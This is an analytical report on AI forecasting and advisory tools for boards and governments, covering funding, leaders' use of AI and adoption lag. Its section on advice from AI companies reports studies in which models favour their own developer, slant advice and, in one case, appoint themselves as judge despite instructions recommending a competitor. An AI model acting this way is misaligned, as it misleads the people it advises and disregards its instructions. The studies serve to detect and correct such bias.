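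Coding products avoid most of the problems above. Their buyers keep most of the benefit and can run the code to see whether it works. AI companies also use their own coding tools heavily. Qureshi contrasts "a handful of projects" on decision-making tools with the billions of dollars going into more broadly capable AI agents. Anthropic's share listing raised $81.3 billion, about 1,600 times as much as Sooth was seeking. However, the same money pays for general models that do both coding and advice, so these figures don't cleanly compare investment in the two.

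None of these sums is revenue, so they are better evidence of what investors and donors expect than of what customers will pay. The most striking earnings figures come from the founders themselves. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another says his company is beating the stock market by 25 per cent. The blog's author believes them but concedes that the stock market result could be luck, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results.

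Even if the claims are true, trading profits are a doubtful way to pay for public wisdom. A forecaster who can beat the market may earn more by keeping forecasts secret than by selling them, because a widely shared forecast moves the price. Excellent advisors could then be available to traders but not to the board.

But companies began building these tools before they were good. FutureSearch started building its forecaster on Claude 2 in 2023. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, recalls that hardly anyone was impressed by the forecaster then. The company now claims that its forecasts are superhuman. Research synthesis tools also have private customers. Most Elicit users ask traditional questions in fields such as biomedicine and pharmaceuticals, but the company is trying to extend the same software to decisions.

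Spending on general models helps too. If Shulman is right that wise advisors will come mostly from scale, a board could get a better advisor without anyone building one for it. This weakens the case for funding tools that the market already wants, though Forethought thinks the market might take a year or two to adjust to what donors do.

### Advice from the companies that build AI

AI developers have the best models and can use them before anyone else. They also have much to gain or lose from what an AI advisor says about AI. In October 2025 Stuhlmüller called for a test of whether ChatGPT is more loyal to OpenAI than to other companies. He argued that publishing the result might change whether people consult ChatGPT, which would give OpenAI a reason to correct any bias.

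Nine months later, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reported several tests of this kind. In one, a user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. The chance is the same whichever company the user names, but Claude models gave lower estimates when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

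Betley and colleagues can't tell whether any single answer is biased, so they compare many. Half of a model's answers about other companies fall below the median of those answers. Suppose 60 per cent of its answers about its own developer fall below that same median, which is the favourable side. If biased answers always fall on that side and unbiased ones split evenly, 20 per cent of the answers about the developer must be biased, because 20 per cent plus half of the remaining 80 per cent makes 60. A board that reads only one memo can't make this calculation.

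In another test, closer to real advice, a research engineer has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper arguing that people can reshape dull jobs in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 per cent when the engineer was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper were also more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. The engineer could therefore get slanted advice even if every paper were real and every summary defensible.

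Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 per cent of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, while most other models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. In their reasoning about the bubble question, Claude models often noted a conflict without saying whether it had affected the estimate. Such a warning is useful, but the reader still doesn't know how far to correct the answer.

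A commenter who had Claude reanalyse the data on the bubble found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across three wordings of the question. Gemini also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, although it has no obvious reason to favour the company. Part of Claude's apparent bias may therefore come from reading the question as one about Anthropic's prospects. One of the researchers replied that the other tests are less ambiguous and still show a bias in Claude models. This is a good reply for the job offer test, because the research on interesting work doesn't depend on who is hiring. But the biases are often small, and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank the companies fairly.

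Some favouritism depends on what a model is told about its identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with the names of rival models. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Claude. The last three rows come from tests through the API, which programmers use to connect to the model.

| Setting | Choices favouring GPT |
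|---|---|
| Public website | 90% |
| API, with no identity given | 51% |
| API, told that it is ChatGPT | 91% |
| API, told that it is Claude | Less than 1% |

The models also preferred whichever company matched the identity that the researchers assigned them. Matching words is very different from advising a board, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and security software.

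The software a company puts around its model can have a similar effect. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which coding agents designed systems for judging matters such as election certification and AI safety. Inside Anthropic's coding software, Claude Opus 4.6 appointed itself as judge 92 per cent of the time, even when the instructions recommended a competitor. Through the API, without that software, it did so 7 per cent of the time. Neither Claude nor OpenAI's Codex gave its own company's code higher marks, so an agent can grade fairly and still appoint itself as judge.

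This kind of bias has some simple remedies. Betley and colleagues had agents pick the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labeled with different models' names. The names influenced the agents' choices, but telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the effect. The board could hide company names, or swap them and repeat the question many times.

These remedies don't address the conflict of interest that matters most to the board. If the board asks whether AI development should slow down, every leading developer has a stake in the answer, and swapping one name for another won't expose a bias they share. That stake doesn't always favour speed, since a company in the lead might gain from rules that hold back its rivals. The experiments above tested favouritism between companies and their models, but none tested how a model answers when asked whether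 its own developer should stop.

### What remains unfunded

Tools for moral reflection have the weakest market. If a company might create and delete digital minds, those minds can't pay for advice on whether this is acceptable, and the company may prefer an advisor that says it is. Donors don't reliably fill this gap. Coefficient Giving said it was more confident in its plans for forecasting than in its plans for sound reasoning more broadly, and forecasting is the part that investors already support. General models will probably get better at moral argument anyway, but mostly through training that rewards answers people approve of.

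Wealthy buyers will pay for help with strategy, but mainly to advance their own interests. A plan for all developers to slow down together would benefit each of them, but each would rather have someone else pay for it. Governments can fund such work, as they do other public goods. If nobody does, the balance of power may become more uneven. Forethought warns that whoever can afford the most computing power could use superior foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

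Independent evaluation is hard to sell because anyone can use the results once they are public. Developers could pay for it, but then the evaluators would depend on the companies they assess. Outside tests may catch problems that developers' own reports miss. Anthropic's reports on recent Claude models describe them as highly honest overall, yet the same models failed most of the new tests in Betley and colleagues' work.

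Evaluation could also draw in private money. In the example of the $70,000 advisor, a reliable public test would let buyers identify good advisors and pay up to $100,000 for them, so their makers could earn a profit without a subsidy. This would work for forecasting accuracy or favouritism towards a developer, which evaluators can measure. It would do much less for moral advice, because evaluators would have to agree on what good advice is before they could certify it.

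## Observed use of AI advice by senior decision-makers

A board can use a reliable public test to decide which advisor to buy, but it still has to use the advisor. The adoption lag, *L* in the timing condition, has four parts. *Access* is the time until leaders can use an advisor on their real questions, with the confidential papers those questions involve. *Trial* is the time they spend testing it on less important questions. *Trust* is the time they need to learn how much weight its advice deserves. *Influence* is the time until the advice changes a decision.

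Nobody appears to have measured the whole lag between AI advice becoming available to senior leaders and influencing their decisions. Public statements and surveys provide some evidence about whether leaders have access to AI and have tried it, and experiments provide some evidence about trust. There is hardly any evidence about whether AI advice changes what leaders decide.

### What political leaders use AI for

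Most of the documented uses are research and drafting. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has AI summarise articles, watch for particular events and make simple presentations. European Pravda's *Премьер Эстонии рассказал, что использует ИИ в своей работе* (2026) reports that some jobs that used to take half a day now take him five minutes. The American senator Tommy Tuberville uses ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). An aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked ChatGPT for comments on a speech that was already written. LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI* reports that the final speech apparently used none of its suggestions.

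Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, came closer to asking for advice. According to Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي".. رئيس الوزراء السويدي يستخدم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2025), he said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, including what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. These are sensible questions, because the answers can be useful to a leader even if the chatbot's judgment is poor. But critics complained that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT, and his spokesman had to explain that no security-sensitive information went into these tools. The chatbots therefore couldn't help him much with decisions that depended on such information.

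South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted an answer from Google's Gemini during a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to check legal facts, not to make a government decision. He was answering critics of a position he already held, so the AI supported his decision rather than changing it. An opposition politician accused him of framing the question to get a favourable reply, and said Gemini had warned that one justification for the officials' attendance could threaten their neutrality. Before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

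Being open about using AI hurt Lee and Kristersson politically, which gives other leaders a reason to keep quiet. When reporters asked Donald Trump in September 2026 how he used AI, he said he didn't want to tell them. Public cases therefore probably understate how much leaders use AI, and may understate its influence even more, since few politicians would volunteer that a chatbot had changed their mind. None of these accounts documents a decision that AI changed. The most likely case may be Peter Kyle, who asked ChatGPT for policy advice while he was Britain's technology secretary, but nobody has shown that the advice changed a policy.

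His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to the government's reply to a freedom-of-information request, reported in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Both ministers use AI in their private lives, so they have access to chatbots and are familiar with them.

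However, a minister who never opens a chatbot may still depend on one. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), based on dozens of interviews about AI in British government, reports that officials use AI to summarise ministers' briefings. One official told Dunn that text from a language model had ended up in an act of parliament. If a summary leaves out the strongest objection to a policy, AI has influenced the minister, who has neither tested it nor come to trust it. Such influence can come very quickly, but it doesn't satisfy the timing condition, because nobody has checked whether the tool is good enough for the decision.

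### What surveys of companies show

Chief executives are more willing than politicians to say they would act on AI advice. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,000 chief executives in an early 2026 IBM survey said they were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. IBM sells AI, and the figure measures comfort with AI advice, not use of it. In the same survey, 53 per cent said their AI investment was still mainly for pilots and experiments.

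They also estimated that AI already makes a quarter of operational decisions, such as updating prices or rerouting shipments, without human intervention. A company can learn to trust a pricing system within weeks, but that experience gives it little basis for judging the same system's advice on handing over AI research.

Internal rules add to the delay. In another IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, 75 per cent reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action driven by AI (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). Some of this delay is presumably worthwhile.

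McKinsey's annual survey is the best measure of how organisations' adoption of AI changes over time. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

The figures for large companies give a rough estimate of how far the typical company trails the leaders. Adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of having adopted it grow by a constant factor each year. Here the odds grew from 0.37 to 0.67 in a year, a factor of 1.8. At that rate, adoption takes about 3.7 years to spread from a tenth of large companies to half of them. This estimate uses only two surveys, which may have reached different companies. Scaling agents is also a much bigger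 change than giving a board an advisor, because it means reorganising the work of thousands of people, while a board has perhaps a dozen members. So 3.7 years is probably too long for a board that wants advice, but it suggests how far behind organisations may fall if they wait for others to go first.

### When people follow advice and when they ignore it

People can misjudge AI advice in two ways. *Automation bias* is relying too much on a machine, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Strong aversion will give an institution a long lag. Strong automation bias will make the lag seem short, but the institution will follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

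Nextgov's *Trust Me, I'm An Artificial Intelligence From Washington* (2019) describes an American army experiment in which players could consult an AI partner during a game. Many of those who said they were familiar with the game ignored the AI, and they did significantly worse than players who claimed to know less. People who had said beforehand that they were likely to trust an AI also used it less than people who were unsure. This is a good reason to discount the survey answers of the 64 per cent of chief executives who say they are comfortable with AI input.

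Higher stakes seem to increase aversion to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) presents two experiments in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tried it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

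This suggests that an advisor could shorten a board's trust stage by giving its sources and reasons. But the experiment measured whether people approved strikes, and a higher approval rate isn't necessarily better. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that people are poor at noticing false claims, so detail helps only if the board checks it.

Behaviour in the field may also differ from behaviour in experiments. A reader of Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, a blog post about the experiments, pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved some AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. That speed is hard to reconcile with strong aversion to AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reporting was probably wrong about how quickly operators decided. Even so, people in an experiment don't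 face the pressure of a commander waiting for an answer or a quota of targets to meet.

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Each cadet saw a series of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

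When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences in age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as thoroughly tested, but whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that people with the right training respond to evidence of reliability. However, Kahn and colleagues can't show that training was the cause, and a cadet identifying an aircraft is doing a very different task from a minister judging a treaty.

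They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean severe aversion. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total for the cadets, 516, almost matches the number of easy rounds that should have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). So the 45 per cent probably includes many trials in which people were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

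Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern they found to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. If leaders follow the same pattern, it is dangerous to let an AI advisor influence a large decision in the first months of using it.

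People may respond differently to AI advice when the decision is a moral one. In realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may give an AI tool's output no weight. A board making decisions about digital minds might likewise read an AI advisor's memo and still do what it had already planned.

Decision-makers are sometimes right to ignore an advisor. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extrapolate share price trends too far, are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who disregarded such a forecast would show up in a survey as slow to adopt AI, despite having made the better decision.

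### Why accurate human forecasts spread so slowly

Human forecasting is the nearest precedent for a source of good advice with a public track record. Superforecasters had shown their accuracy by 2015, yet few institutions routinely use such forecasts in their decisions. If institutions were as slow to use AI advisors, *L* would be more than ten years, which is longer than any plausible window.

In his 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden admits that he doesn't know much about why forecasting failed to take off, but guesses that its practices aren't useful enough to let an outsider who forecasts well outcompete an experienced professional who doesn't. Many of the practices are useful, such as putting probabilities on the questions that matter to a decision and tracking how often the people one listens to are right, but a good forecaster with no background in diplomacy still can't replace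 a diplomat. The practices therefore spread only as existing professions slowly change their habits.

He expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily because people already measure AI systems with numbers, so getting AI to state probabilities and be scored on them doesn't require overcoming a profession's reluctance. He also expects AI to eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that people will have strong incentives to switch. An AI that forecasts well, can draw on the diplomatic history, reads every relevant language and answers in ten minutes could compete with the diplomat in a way the superforecaster couldn't.

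The first reason explains why AI forecasts will exist and have scores, but a lack of scored forecasts wasn't really the problem with human forecasting either. The important obstacle is that ministers are reluctant to ask for a probability, because asking creates a record that opponents can quote later, whoever produced the number. However, a leader can consult an AI in private without admitting ignorance to a colleague, an advantage Finnveden doesn't mention.

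The second reason is stronger, but it may apply too late. The incentive to switch becomes overwhelming when AI is better than experts at most of their work, and by then the board may already have handed over its research. Until then, AI forecasters will be much like human ones, more accurate on some questions but easy to ignore. Finnveden would therefore like forecasting services to start working with important institutions as soon as the services work well, or even earlier. He thinks AI companies are a good place to begin, and guesses that it may be better to improve the tools outside government first because governments are harder to work with. This would shorten the lag for the companies but not for the people who are supposed to check them.

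### The danger of trusting an advisor too early

Starting early also risks trust lock-in. Forethought describes this as a loop in which people adopt tools they trust, and tools gain trust because many people have adopted them. The loop is harmless if the first popular tool is a good one. It could go wrong if somebody with an agenda builds a tool that passes for a neutral source of advice. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre tool wins users before anything better exists.

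Practising on early AI tools could help a board use a better advisor in time, but it could also leave the board attached to a worse one. Suppose a good advisor appears in January and the board has to decide in December. A board with no experience of AI advice needs 18 months to start using it, which is too long. A board that has practised on an earlier, worse tool needs only 6 months, if it is willing to switch. Let *p* be the probability that it stays with the old tool. Practice then leads to good advice in time with probability 1 − *p* and poor advice with probability *p*. If poor advice does as much harm as good advice does good, practising is worthwhile as long as *p* is below a half. If poor advice does twice as much harm, *p* has to be below a third.

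Forethought replies that developing tools earlier may not make bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. If everyone who worries about lock-in avoids building tools, the advantage will go to someone who doesn't worry about it.

This reply is convincing where people will soon adopt something anyway. Kristersson was asking chatbots for second opinions in 2025 without encouragement from anyone, so his choice was between a better tool and a worse one. The reply is less convincing where leaders would otherwise have waited. If advocates persuade a cautious legislature to adopt an AI advisor on digital minds two years before anyone can evaluate one, they create a first mover that needn't have existed. Forethought shares some of this concern. It worries that people may adopt tools for conceptual research too easily, before anyone has good ways to tell whether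 they help.

Its main remedy is to let outsiders inspect and test these tools so that people can resolve disputes about which ones deserve trust. Institutions could also reduce *p* by becoming attached to a procedure for testing AI advisors instead of a particular product. A board could keep a list of past questions, with the outcomes and each advisor's answers, and ask every new advisor the same questions. This would give the board its own evidence for switching and preserve most of the experience it had gained with the old tool. The board would need to add questions for each new model.

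### An estimate of the lag

The table gives a range for each stage, first for the board of an AI company that has prepared to use an advisor and then for a government that hasn't. The figures are judgments based on little evidence.

| Stage | Prepared AI company | Unprepared government |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0–1 month | 3–9 months |
| Trial | 3–6 months | 4–9 months |
| Trust | 1–5 months | 3–9 months |
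| Influence | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
| Total | 5–15 months | 13–39 months |

An AI company can give its directors its newest model immediately, while a government has to buy a version that is safe for confidential papers. The minimum trial lasts about one season of a forecasting tournament, since a shorter one would leave too few resolved questions to judge by. The upper figures for trust and influence at the company add up to eight months, close to the nine that RAND's analysts may have needed to brief the Air Force, which had asked for their advice. The ranges for influence also allow for scheduling, since many boards meet quarterly and governments make many of their large commitments in annual budgets.

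A sensible overall range is therefore about five months to a little over three years. The earlier assumptions of 6 months for a ready company and 18 months for an unready institution are both towards the quick end of their ranges. The total assumes that the stages follow one another. An institution could save several months by testing an advisor while negotiating secure access to it. An institution in a crisis could also save several months, since officials may adopt in a week what they would normally debate for a year, but most of the savings would come from shortening the trial and the time spent building trust.

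The range also leaves out institutions that never adopt an advisor. There could be many of these, judging by the history of human forecasting. The range applies only to advice that a trial can test, which excludes most advice on the moral status of digital minds.

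## Attempts to speed up judgment-improving AI

Making a government ready for AI advice six months sooner helps as much as making a good advisor exist six months earlier. Call the time left over once decision-makers have begun to heed an advisor the *margin*:

margin = *D* − *A* − *L*.

Advice comes in time if the margin is at least zero, and differential acceleration works if it increases the margin, either by lengthening the window or by shortening the lag. If the lag is 26 months, the middle of the range for an unprepared government, and the window is 12 months, the margin is −14 months. A project that saved six months would still leave the advice eight months late unless other projects made up the difference.

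### Four ways to gain time

In their 2025 article for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up a chosen AI application: improving data and tests, improving scaffolding and post-training, giving it a larger share of computing power, and removing obstacles that have little to do with AI.

Data and tests mainly bring *A* forward. One of their suggestions is to collect mistakes that people have already identified and use them to build AI that helps people avoid big mistakes. An entry could record what an organisation knew when it delegated some work, what it decided and what it overlooked. Developers could train the board's advisor on some of these cases and hold back others to test whether it notices what the organisation missed. The test results would also shorten *L*, because the board could look at them before relying on the advisor. However, the collection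 would leave out mistakes that nobody ever recognised.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly, because developers can train against a good benchmark automatically and will compete to do well on it.

Scaffolding brings *A* forward too. Forethought has proposed a tool that looks for ways a precise forecasting question could miss what the user wanted to know. If the board asks whether a handover would be safe, a forecasting system might turn this into "Will the company report a serious incident within a year?" The tool would point out that the company could have an incident and not report it. Developers could probably build a rough version with existing models.

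Hindustan Times reports that startups and tinkerers are already making the best AI forecasters by adding their own tricks to large companies' models. Some use models from different companies to research parts of a question and debate the answer. Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' records to decide whose views to use. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of model progress, which suggests that such additions can matter, at least where forecasts can be scored against outcomes.

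Assigning computing power will become a more effective way to speed up an application as AI takes over research, because the company can then put more AI labour on it. Someone could ask an AI company to adopt a rule now that reserves part of that labour for its advisor. Suppose finishing the advisor takes as much computing power as the whole company uses in three days. That would take 300 days with 1 per cent of the company's computing power and 30 days with 10 per cent, so *A* would come nine months earlier. The real gain would be smaller, since some steps have to wait for others and people have to check the results. The rule might also delay *D* slightly by taking computing power away from capabilities research. But a company that adopts the rule voluntarily can drop it when a rival catches up, which is when the board would most need it.

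Removing other obstacles shortens *L*. A government could build a secure system that lets officials use AI on confidential papers, which Kristersson's chatbots were never given. If the system were ready before a good AI advisor existed, the government could connect the advisor when it arrived and save most of the three to nine months that arranging access might otherwise take.

Trust may be harder to build than a secure system. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that half the public would consider even a perfectly fair model left-wing and the other half would consider it right-wing. The reader suggested developing a separate model whose training data anyone could inspect. This might shorten *L*, but a model built on a small budget would probably trail the leading ones, so *A* would come later.

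### Who else the tools would help

An AI advisor that predicts how a rival government will react to a treaty can also predict how it will react to a threat. Forethought calls its proposed tools for forecasting, scenario planning and political analysis "double-edged swords", and expects them to do the most good if many people have them. When many people see the same analysis, it becomes harder to mislead them or exploit what they don't know. Forethought's best guess is that developing the tools would be good overall, but it says people should revisit that judgement.

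Distributing AI advisors broadly only partly solves unequal access, because people with the same software may have very different amounts of computing power to run it. Access is most unequal when a company reserves computing power internally, because the company gets the advisor first and can decide who else may use it.

The objection also applies to data, since a collection of misleading arguments could train an AI to notice them or to write better ones. It is weakest for projects that remove obstacles to adoption, because the people running them can choose whom to help. For instance, a secure system that gives a parliamentary committee access to an AI advisor strengthens a body that is supposed to check the government. But if the advisor is misaligned, easier access gives it more influence over the committee, so even this project requires testing the advisor first.

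### How much time, and for how long

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, because companies will build valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible. They estimate that the tools with the most obvious market could be brought forward by weeks, and tools that promise less profit, are harder to imagine or face some other obstacle possibly by years. They expect some gain because AI offers more opportunities than people and money have yet reached, so moving some of both to a neglected tool should speed it up.

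These are guesses, and the article has no past cases to check them against. The argument that small gains can matter is stronger. At METR's 89-day doubling rate, six months is two doublings of the time horizon, so an advisor that arrives that much earlier might come before the capability that forces the decision.

However, a gain can disappear if donors pay for a tool that a company would have built next year, because the company may build something else instead. Finnveden's article for Forethought offers two tests for finding projects with lasting benefits. A project should use growing computing power instead of relying on knowledge that people write in by hand, and it should avoid problems that industry already has strong reasons to solve.

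Training on forecasting questions written by AI passes the first test, but a bot that always follows the same hand-written steps doesn't. Teaching AI agents to work on longer tasks fails the second test, because every large developer already wants that. A project can also pass the second test when it begins and fail it later. Much of the work on short-range forecasting bots looked neglected when Finnveden wrote in 2024, but it now fails the test.

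Some research on people passes both tests and has to start early. Finnveden wants to find out which arguments, and which ways of talking to an AI, lead people towards the truth. Past-casting works only for AI, because people already know last year's news. To learn how people's forecasts turn out a year after talking to an AI, researchers have to start at least a year before they need the answer.

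Forethought's appendices give similar advice about work that may become obsolete. They favour high-quality datasets over scaffolds built for one model. They also favour aiming for near-term gains, because it is easier to guess what AI systems will look like in the near future.

In March 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should already focus on speeding up useful AI applications. They expected that more than half might sensibly do so later. These applications include alignment research, information security and the detection of new pathogens, so the 30 per cent covers more than work on AI advisors.

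They give three reasons. AI will do a growing share of the important work, so people who help direct it can achieve more than they could by doing the work themselves. Few people have explored the area. And builders can work side by side, whereas people who want to change policy often compete for the attention of the same few officials. These are good reasons to move more people into the area, but they don't establish whether the right share is 10, 30 or 50 per cent.

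In 2025, one reader of the proposal dropped several other projects to recruit people for this work full-time. He soon found it hard to mobilise a large part of the field. He also asked what the datasets were for, because he saw few existing applications, if any, that he wanted to support wholeheartedly. He thought the field most lacked people who could find out what users need and build it. If he is right, moving 30 per cent of the field at once would produce many tools that nobody had asked for, and it would be better to start with people who know a particular ministry or company well.

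### When the work speeds up AI itself

Work on better advisors might also speed up AI in general and bring *D* forward. In reply, Forethought first considers applications that have little to do with AI research, such as negotiation tools. These could still shorten the time available by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, but they could also lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small.

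They accept that other applications may have larger side effects. For those, they would weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. The margin helps with part of this comparison. The invented figures below show how different the results can be.

| Project | *A* earlier by | *L* shorter by | *D* earlier by | Change in margin |
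|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure system for confidential papers | 0 months | 6 months | 0 months | +6 months |
| Treaty negotiation tool | 4 months | 0 months | 0 months | +4 months |
| Better memory during long tasks | 4 months | 0 months | 3 months | +1 month |
| Learning from far fewer examples | 12 months | 0 months | 15 months | −3 months |

Better memory adds a month to the margin but could still be a mistake, because it brings *D* forward by three months. Everyone whose work has to be finished before *D* loses that time, including alignment researchers who get little help from the advisor. A project that brings *D* forward is therefore worthwhile only if it widens the margin considerably.

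Dai worries in particular about AI that learns from far fewer examples, since this ability would help with AI research as much as with judgment. He asks how people working on good reasoning could make sure they don't succeed before the world is ready in other respects, such as alignment.

Goldhaber would rely on expert feedback and scaffolding instead, and he thinks systems of several AI agents are less likely to improve the underlying models directly. This is probably true at first, but a developer can record the reasoning that a good scaffold produces and train the next model on it. Halawi and colleagues did something close to this when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on reasoning that had led to more accurate forecasts than the human crowd's.

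Feedback from AI researchers carries a similar risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that people who want to automate a field of research should save more working notes and conversations for training. Finished papers seldom record when a researcher gave up on an idea, and the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues were bad at giving up on ideas. An AI advisor might learn when to reconsider from AI researchers' notes, but those notes would also help fix one of the main weaknesses of AI that does AI research. It would be safer to start with notes from diplomats or historians.

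Finnveden's tests don't rule out this danger. A method that used computing power to produce good training feedback in fields with little data would pass the first test, and would pass the second until industry adopted it. It might also be one of the largest advances in AI capabilities in years. Finnveden seems aware of the problem, since he advises against working on pre-training with artificial data, partly because it would be so useful for capabilities that other researchers will do it anyway.

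The objection mostly doesn't apply to projects that shorten *L*, except for any excitement they create. It also doesn't apply to reserving computing power, provided that the power is taken from capabilities research rather than added to the total. Scaffolding is fairly safe when it serves a narrow purpose, such as checking treaty proposals, but much less safe when it helps with any long task. The safety of data projects depends almost entirely on what the data is about.

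### What people have tried

Most attempts so far have been small and recent. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran its fellowship on AI for human reasoning from July to October 2025, for researchers and builders who wanted to start pilot projects in coordination and better reasoning. It offered stipends, expert guidance and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone involved later told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several of the projects were continuing, some with FLF's support, and that FLF hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships.

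In 2026 FLF held a competition for ways of using AI to investigate difficult questions and turn the findings into a reliable store of knowledge that others could extend. Its *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* gives three test cases: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. The foundation set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000, and on 1 October announced that it had awarded more than $200,000.

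The dispute over COVID's origin shows why such tools might be useful. In early 2024, two well-prepared people debated it for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake and reached opposite conclusions. Both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. Six separate calculations from the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Software that let a reader find the few assumptions behind such a large gap would help. It could show the board why one adviser calls a handover safe and another calls it reckless.

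FLF asked whether each entry would help someone reason better and whether it would improve as AI did, which is close to Finnveden's first test. But the COVID question has no settled answer, so the judges had to rely on how helpful the tools seemed, which experiments on flattery and persuasion suggest is an unreliable guide to how helpful they are. The collider case is a better check in this respect because scientists agree on the answer, so a tool that made the danger look serious would have failed.

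In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026), one of the winners, describes his tool HowTruthful, which shows a statement with a five-point rating of its truth and lists arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own rating and page, so readers can keep following the reasoning to deeper levels. Lewis writes that the prize convinced him other people cared about the idea, and that one organiser's wording gave him a clearer way to explain it, as a tool that makes reasoning easy to scrutinise. Such encouragement may keep a developer working on a tool with little commercial demand, but the tool would still be far from changing anyone's decisions.

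Other funders have also backed small projects. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* reports that its grants programme, which gives people 90 days to build a prototype, has backed more than 100 projects. A later grant went to Steve Rathje for an AI that avoids flattery but is still enjoyable to use. That is a sensible target, since people in Naveed and Fain's experiment found the most accurate version of a model less satisfying than the others.

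The *AI Philosophy Competition* offers $11,000 for essays written mainly by AI. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. The judges, who include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, can award nearly half the money for inventive methods. Every entrant has to explain how they produced their essays, and these explanations may be more useful than the winning essays because other people could try the same methods on new questions.

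Forethought has mostly produced ideas for others to build. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines 19 technologies in five groups, including software that marks persuasive but misleading sentences, assistants that warn people before they do something they might regret, and systems that check whether parties are keeping an agreement without revealing the parties' secrets. The designs are at an early stage, and Forethought expects the most useful versions could look quite different.

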